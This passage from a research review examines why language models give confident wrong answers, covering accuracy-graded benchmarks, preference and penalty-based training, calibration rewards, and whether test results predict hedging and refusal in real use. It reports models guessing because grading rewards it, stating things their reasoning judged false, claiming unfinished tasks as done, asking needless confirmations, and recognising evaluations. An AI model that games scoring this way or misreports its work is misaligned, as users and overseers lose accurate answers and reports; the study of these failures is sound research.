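Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off and the total that the training text gives them. The factor of two arises because a falsehood above the cut-off makes up more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, but only 1/(2|E|) of the test.

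Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is true and 364 are false, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as false and misclassifies the true half of the test, an error rate of 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

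A model could avoid all such errors by always replying "I don't know". The bound allows this because the model would then say "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, which makes δ large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, scaling them all down or up would fit the text better. The theorem therefore applies to models that imitate text closely, and may no longer apply after later training. Vempala said in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training could in principle reduce these errors to zero.

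Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, allow a simpler estimate of the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors come mostly from facts the model never saw, rather than facts it saw once and forgot. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a large sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. So about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people who aren't in the training text, and the model can only guess the answers. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because those appear many times.

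The full bound subtracts corrections that are small when there are many possible wrong answers and a lot of training data. It also assumes that there is no pattern to learn, which makes it a poor explanation for invented references. Most publications appear many times in the training text, on author pages and in other papers' reference lists, yet models are notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

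### Why accuracy grading rewards a guess

Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. The proof that guessing is the best strategy takes two lines:

1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0.
2. At least one of the finitely many possible answers is right, so their probabilities add up to at least 1, at least one is above zero, and giving that answer beats abstaining.

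Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and it never scores less than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare two imaginary models that are identical except that one always signals when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on most benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that only WildBench, which uses real users' requests, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even so, its marking guide might give "I don't know" fewer points (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

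The proof identifies the highest-scoring strategy, but it doesn't show that training finds it. It also doesn't explain why models hedge so little, since adding "probably" to an answer doesn't lower its score under accuracy grading.

The theory also doesn't show that a model treats a test prompt differently from a real one. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always in exam mode, which suggests that it guesses as readily for a user as for an examiner. A model could learn to guess only on tests if its training rewarded guessing in test-like prompts and penalised it elsewhere, but the proof doesn't depend on the model recognising a test.

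### Training on preferences

The lack of hedges more likely comes from preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones (such as "I'm certain it's") and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human raters also marked down hedges but didn't favour emphasis. Preference training of this kind therefore favours plain statements, and confident errors are worded the same way.

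A hedged reply may score badly because its content is worse, so *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolates the effect of stated confidence by attaching different confidence scores to the same reply. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the reply.

Moon measured overconfidence in four open model families, using the models' internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence is the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of questions answered correctly. Between supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and preference optimisation, it rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed (−0.005). With that average rise, a model that was right 60% of the time and 65% confident would become about 74% confident and still be right about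 60% of the time.

The models still had the information about which answers were doubtful. Preference training had mostly pushed their probabilities towards the extremes, and applying a single correction to all of a model's answers removed nearly all of the difference. The models scored better under the stated scoring rule after preference training than before it. The four families share much of their training data, so their results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

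### Training on right answers

Reasoning models usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and only correct answers earn a reward. This uses accuracy grading directly as a training signal, so if the theory is right, it should make models abstain less.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason can make them less likely to abstain. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including one that asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on mathematics problems with necessary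 information removed, although mathematics was a focus of their training. They often invented the missing details.

The researchers also followed one model family, Tulu 3, through its training. Abstention improved on most kinds of unanswerable question during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse after training on verifiable rewards. Preference training can therefore make a model's probabilities too high while making it better at declining some questions. Abstention on questions with missing context, however, dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too few such questions.

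Raising the thinking limit for one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

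The 24% figure includes some hedging as well as abstention, because the judge model counted replies with caveats as abstentions. It also comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and the results for OpenAI's o1 with more reasoning were mixed. Unanswerable questions are a different problem from obscure ones. A model trained only on problems with solutions may have learned that every problem has one, regardless of what it has learned about guessing.

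Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with ten paragraphs of text, sometimes with the paragraphs needed for the answer removed. Training on right answers alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. The trained model was evidently close to claiming certainty every time, because the AUROC of its confidence was 0.50 and a model that always claims 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. The lower calibration error is therefore not evidence of better self-knowledge. On six other sets of questions, training hardly changed accuracy but raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

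### Charging for errors during training

Penalising wrong answers in training should teach a model to abstain, if rewarding only right ones teaches it to guess. After finding that stated penalties barely affected existing models, Mohamadi and colleagues made the same scoring rule the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties on the harder competition problems in MATH. The table shows the results on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each.

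| Penalty in training (L) | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 4.2% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 removed 8.7 wrong answers per 100 attempts, but it also removed 25.6 right ones. That is about 2.9 right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided, so the higher penalty is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

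Most of the benefit came with a penalty of 1, when the model lost only 0.9 right answers per 100 and gave 5.2 fewer wrong ones. (About 1.4 of those 5.2 were badly formatted replies, which the study counts as wrong.) That trade is worthwhile even if an error does only a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but lost 24.8 more right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

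The abstentions were well chosen. The model with a penalty of 1 abstained on at least half of its attempts at 154 problems. The model with no penalty was right 33.6% of the time on those problems, compared with 88.5% overall. The model with a penalty of 10 abstained that often on 878 problems, on which the unpenalised model was right 75.2% of the time. Abstaining on these gave up many right answers, but at that penalty a model should answer only when it is more than 91% sure.

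Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, it briefly abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering most of them while still declining nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model gave time or effort as the reason, such as the puzzle taking too long. Sometimes it gave up just before reaching a solution that the unpenalised model found.

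On medical exam questions, the same small model was right half the time without a penalty. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it answered almost none. Training with penalties taught the model when to decline but couldn't give it medical knowledge it lacked.

The medical experiment also compares training with prompting in the same model. Before penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 slightly lowered abstention, from 6.6% to 5.9%, although a higher penalty should raise it. The two copies trained with penalties of 1 and 5 abstained on 46% and 93% of the questions.

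### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical for a general assistant, which may get a trivia question and a question about drug doses from the same user. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied between problems and was stated in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

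A model can do fairly well in such training without reading the penalty. The five penalties (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) average 3.6, so a model that ignores them earns the same average reward as it would under a fixed penalty of 3.6. When the researchers trained a model with a fixed penalty of 3.6, it did slightly better than the model that could see the varying penalty.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out another obstacle. Under their rule with threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and abstaining scores 0. Training compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. If all the replies are answers, raising t lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from questions on which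 it sometimes abstains, and a model that rarely abstains has few of those.

Moon tried a more direct method, training OLMo 3 7B on examples of whether to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The correct choice in each example was based on an estimate of how likely the model's own answer was to be right. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. At the 75% threshold it answered 1% and scored no better than it would have by always abstaining.

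This learned caution also largely disappeared when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words. The model then answered 93–94% of the questions at the 75% threshold, up from 1%. Reinforced Hesitation may depend on wording too. Its MATH prompts stated the scoring rule and offered the choice to abstain, so the results don't show whether those models would also abstain when a user asks a question without those instructions.

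Training on four thresholds instead of two helped somewhat. The model then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%) and scored above zero at two thresholds it hadn't seen. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule behind its training examples closely enough. The request for brevity again made it answer 93% of the questions.

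Qwen2.5-7B did better with only two thresholds, scoring above zero at the unseen 75% threshold, although Moon trained it only once. Its training examples may have been more useful than OLMo's. At the 90% threshold, Moon trained Qwen to answer 29% of the questions, but trained OLMo to answer only 3% and abstain on the rest.

### A separate answer checker

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with leaving the model unchanged and training a second component to check its answers. They used Qwen3-14B and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. One checker, a simple filter, took the model's own assessment of its answer, as Moon's program did, and adjusted it using 500 questions with known answers. The other, which they call a selector, was a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Both released an answer only if its estimated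 probability of being right was above the threshold.

The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Always abstaining would again score zero.

| System | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four versions trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
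| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Original model with selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released 1.5 times as many answers as the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two of 2,000. On NQ-Open, the selector still scored below zero because Terven and colleagues had adjusted its probabilities on TriviaQA, and the adjustment was not accurate enough for the new questions. At the 65% threshold, 46% of the answers it released there were wrong, when at most 35% should have been.

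Training the model itself helped, since all four trained versions scored far above the original model with the threshold in its prompt. But the comparisons between the four versions, which tested ways of improving the training, were inconclusive. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold had no clear benefit. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 points in the model whose reward depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points in one whose reward did not.

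The program that scored answers by matching them to a list was sometimes too strict. In a deliberately uneven sample of 150 replies, a human reviewer with AI assistance judged that 40 replies it had marked wrong were correct. Correcting those labels left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to report how sure it is and leave the decision to whoever knows the stakes. Damani and colleagues do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

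c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so honest confidence pays best. With honest confidence the reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

The choice of formula matters because the wrong one can reward a model for giving an answer it knows is false. A common alternative penalises confidence by its logarithm, with no limit on the penalty. Under that rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

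On the questions with missing paragraphs, RLCR lowered calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on right answers alone, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). In a separate experiment on mathematics, it lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain on the questions with missing paragraphs came from the reward. Without the step in which the model reasons about its uncertainty, the error was still 0.09, while adding that step to the ordinary model lowered its error only to 0.34.

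On unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21, about half that of the original model but still large enough to mislead a user who takes the percentages literally. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. RLCR trains the model to express confidence in numbers rather than hedging words, so a product would still have to show the figure or turn "60%" into suitable wording.

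Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with Reinforced Hesitation on MATH, using a program to withhold any answer whose stated confidence was below the correctness threshold. With a penalty of 1, the results were similar: RLCR gave 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong answers, and the Reinforced Hesitation model trained for that penalty gave 87.6% and 6.3%. With a penalty of 10, both methods gave under 3% wrong answers, but RLCR gave 42.7% right answers, compared with 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation.

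RLCR's results were nearly identical for penalties of 2 and 5, which means the model hardly ever stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. A program that filters answers by stated confidence can't make finer distinctions than the model does. RLCR loses some answers, but it needs only one model, and a user or developer can change the threshold without retraining it.

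## Do test results predict refusal and hedging in real use?

Answering this directly would require giving the same model the same requests in a test and in ordinary use, and counting refusals and hedges the same way in both. Outside researchers can run the test but rarely see private conversations, while developers, who can see them, mostly publish rates for other behaviours. The closest comparison, from OpenAI, covers some related failures, such as hiding uncertainty, but has no category for hedging or for refusing harmless requests.

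### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. They remove users' identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

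The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real rates. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for four of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use | GPT-5.2 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
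| States something as true after reasoning that it isn't | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Claims to have finished a task without doing so | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Asks for needless confirmation or clarification | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |

Three of the four forecasts were within 40% of the real rate, but the one for knowingly false statements was too low by a factor of 2.5. In the first three rows, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. The replays were more useful for needless clarification, where the rate fell by more than half. Across all 20 behaviours, replays were also more useful when the rate changed more. They beat the assumption of no change for only 11 of the 20 behaviours overall, but for 8 of the 11 whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

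Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

The ChatGPT rates are much lower than the confident-error rates in earlier sections. About one reply in 400 hid uncertainty, whereas a third of the attempted answers in the study by Sadi and colleagues were wrong and unhedged. But the ChatGPT figures are shares of all replies, including many that contain no factual claim. The grader also checks the model's reasoning for doubts missing from the reply, so it probably wouldn't count a false date if the reasoning showed no doubt about it. The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with attachments, users who don't share their data, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex.

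GPT-5.2 rarely recognized replays as tests. When the researchers asked it whether a conversation was an evaluation or real use, it labeled 5.1% of replays as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. The figure was 99.9% for AIME, a mathematics competition, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But while solving the AIME problems, GPT-5.2 mentioned how its work would be graded or overseen in the reasoning for only 1.5% of replies, compared with 0.1% in real use.

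Anthropic reports something similar for Claude Sonnet 5. The model's internal activity largely distinguishes evaluations from real use, but the company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Tests made from difficult conversations

Developers publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards. Many of the tests in OpenAI's cards use real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.2 card that the error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Such a test could still be useful if its score rose and fell with the error rate in real use.

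Williams and colleagues checked whether test results predicted real use for nine kinds of content that a model should refuse to produce, over three successive releases. The rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in seven. In three of the six cases they missed, the difficult prompts showed no change because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism.

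In one of the other misses, disallowed replies to difficult test prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. This is the best available evidence on whether refusal tests predict real refusals, but it covers only harmful requests that a model should have refused, so it doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

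OpenAI tests factual accuracy in a similar way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measures how often the new reply contains any error, and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI expects error rates on this test to be much higher than in real use. Choosing these conversations also puts the models that made the reported errors at a disadvantage, which may account for part of any improvement.

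The size of an improvement also depends on the prompts. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, but only 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations that users had flagged.

OpenAI also published error rates for GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. The table gives these figures, from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

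| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major false claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is a useful check, since a model can avoid errors by saying less. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made almost as many correct claims per reply as o3, so its lower error rate didn't come from short or evasive answers. The chart doesn't show how many of the wrong claims were hedged.

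The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 card gives very different figures for the same version of GPT-5. On prompts resembling real conversations, 1.1% of its claims were wrong, about a quarter of the original 4.5%, and 7.3% of its replies had a major error, about one and a half times the original rate. OpenAI had most likely changed the prompts, the grading or the browsing settings. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% of wrong claims with GPT-5's original 4.5% would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress.

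### When the test and the product run different systems

A model can also refuse more in a test than in real use because the software around it differs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safety filter that stopped some prompts before they reached the model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps sent these prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them. Most evaluators used the API, where the same prompts got a refusal unless the evaluator had set up the same fallback.

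An evaluator could therefore record a refusal where an app user would have received an answer. This difference doesn't depend on the prompt's wording or on whether the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic says the filter triggers in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests. The 5% figure is one of the few published from real use, but it counts sessions rather than prompts, so it isn't comparable to a benchmark's refusal rate.

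A product's instructions can also change results. OpenAI's tests for deceptive replies leave out the standard instructions that its products use to prevent them. In a separate test of office tasks, also described in the GPT-6 Astra card, adding the product's policy on when to ask for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate hardly changed (3.4% and 3.0%). Testing without the policy would have overstated the risk from Sol much more than the risk from Astra.

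### Wrong answers and abstentions on Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that reports abstentions as well as right and wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

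The figures Kalai and colleagues published in 2025 for another benchmark, SimpleQA, show how this works. The reasoning version of GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By the Omniscience formula, its hallucination rate is 26 / (26 + 52), or 33%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, so its rate is 75 / (75 + 1), or 99%.

GPT-5-mini answered 48% of the questions, and 26 of every 48 answers were wrong, so its selective risk was 54%. The metric's name makes it easy to mistake the model's 33% for the share of its answers that were wrong.

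A knowledgeable model can have a high hallucination rate because the formula leaves out right answers. Suppose two models each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong. The first gets 60 right and abstains on 10, while the second gets 20 right and abstains on 50. Their hallucination rates are 75% and 38%. The first model is more useful, though it is worse at recognising what it doesn't know.

Claude Fable 5 had this kind of profile. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first on the benchmark's accuracy measure and on its overall index, which balances knowledge against invented facts, but only 15th at avoiding hallucination. This ranking is probably out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the model with newer versions, including Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

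Omniscience can't show how often a model hedges or abstains in real use, because its questions look like a quiz and models answer them without the web search that many products provide. It also counts "I think it's 1987, but I'm not sure" as an attempted answer, just like "1987" alone.

### What logs of real queries can show

Watson and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 real queries. According to Sadi and colleagues' summary, queries with missing details or deeply nested clauses were associated with more hallucination. But nobody assigned those features at random. People may leave out details more often when they ask about obscure subjects, and models would make more mistakes on those subjects even if the queries were complete.

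Researchers could use logs of this kind to measure how often models hedge in ordinary use, and whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. That association is enough for a user deciding how far to trust a "probably", even if its cause is unknown. But the researchers would have to work out the right answer to each query themselves, since real queries don't come with one. They also couldn't tell from logs alone whether a missing detail made the model hedge, or whether the model would have hedged more in a test.

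Someone who counts only wrong answers per query in a log could conclude that vague questions are harmless. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5% of all prompts, because models often asked for the detail. But right answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

Asking the same question in complete and incomplete forms controls for question difficulty. In 469 cases, a model answered both forms. It was right only on the complete form in 97 cases and only on the incomplete form in 20. A study of test framing could use the same approach.

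### A study that could measure the effect

The study would give each model the same harmless problem several times and change only one sentence. For example:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Neutral | "This question comes from an archive." |
| Test | "This question comes from an evaluation." |
| Real use | "This question comes from a customer." |

The main comparison is between the test and neutral versions, which differ by one phrase. Comparing the neutral version with the plain one shows whether simply adding a sentence changes the reply. The real-use version is there because models sometimes refuse more when told that a situation is real. None of the added sentences mentions safety, accuracy, points or a review, since any of these could encourage caution by itself.

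WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a better source of problems than competitions because it includes the kinds of sums and small programming jobs that people bring to a chatbot. Models recognise almost all competition questions as tests, even without a label. The researchers would change the numbers and names in the WildChat problems, in case a model saw the originals in training, and write an answer key or automatic tests for each one. They would also need problems that models sometimes get wrong, which they could find through pilot runs and leave those runs out of the results.

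**Output format.** Ahmed and colleagues' paired prompts often changed the requested format along with the framing. Here, every version would ask for a short explanation and a final answer on a marked line, so the model could hedge without being asked to. Code would go in a marked block, with the explanation outside it.

To score each reply, a program would compare the number on the marked line with the answer key, or run the code against the tests. People who can't see the added sentence would then label each visible reply as a refusal, an abstention, a request for clarification, a hedged answer or a plain answer. A judge model could do most of the labeling once its labels closely match the human ones.

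The study should test models from several developers and report each model's results separately. An average across models could hide real effects, because the same notice can raise caution in one model and lower it in another. Each model should also answer each problem several times with different random seeds.

For each version, the researchers would report hedging rates separately for right and wrong answers. If hedging rose from 4% to 12% for both, the increase would not help users spot errors.

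This design would measure the effect of a test label, but not the hedging rate in real use. A developer could go further by adding the same sentences to replayed conversations, then applying the same labels to its live traffic. Outside researchers could replay WildChat, but their estimates would be less precise. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. A 2.4-fold error is nearly as large as a threefold rise from 4% to 12%. The error would matter less when comparing two versions of the same prompt, because both would use the same conversations.

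### How many problems it needs

A rise from 4% to 12% is about what Ahmed and colleagues saw at the Medium setting when the prompt praised caution instead of competence. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, with different problems in each version, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hedging rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. This gives

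n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.1056) / 0.0064 ≈ 177

replies per version, or about 200 with a stricter exact test.

Using the same problems in both versions can reduce this number. The study needs about 96 problems if the model hedges in the test version on every problem where it hedges in the neutral version, and about 183 if hedging in one version is unrelated to hedging in the other.

Testing four models on both mathematics and code makes eight comparisons, so a strict correction for multiple testing would raise the number of problems needed to about 300 of each type. Repeating a problem adds less information than testing a new one. If replies to the same problem have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, five replies provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent replies.

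Checking whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones takes more data, because hedges are rare. Suppose the difference is as large as Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges, where 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged ones were wrong. Detecting it would take about 300 answers if 12% of them were hedged, but about 830 if only 4% were. A study with 300 problems could therefore detect the rise in hedging and, in the test version, the difference in error rates, but it would probably miss that difference in the neutral version.
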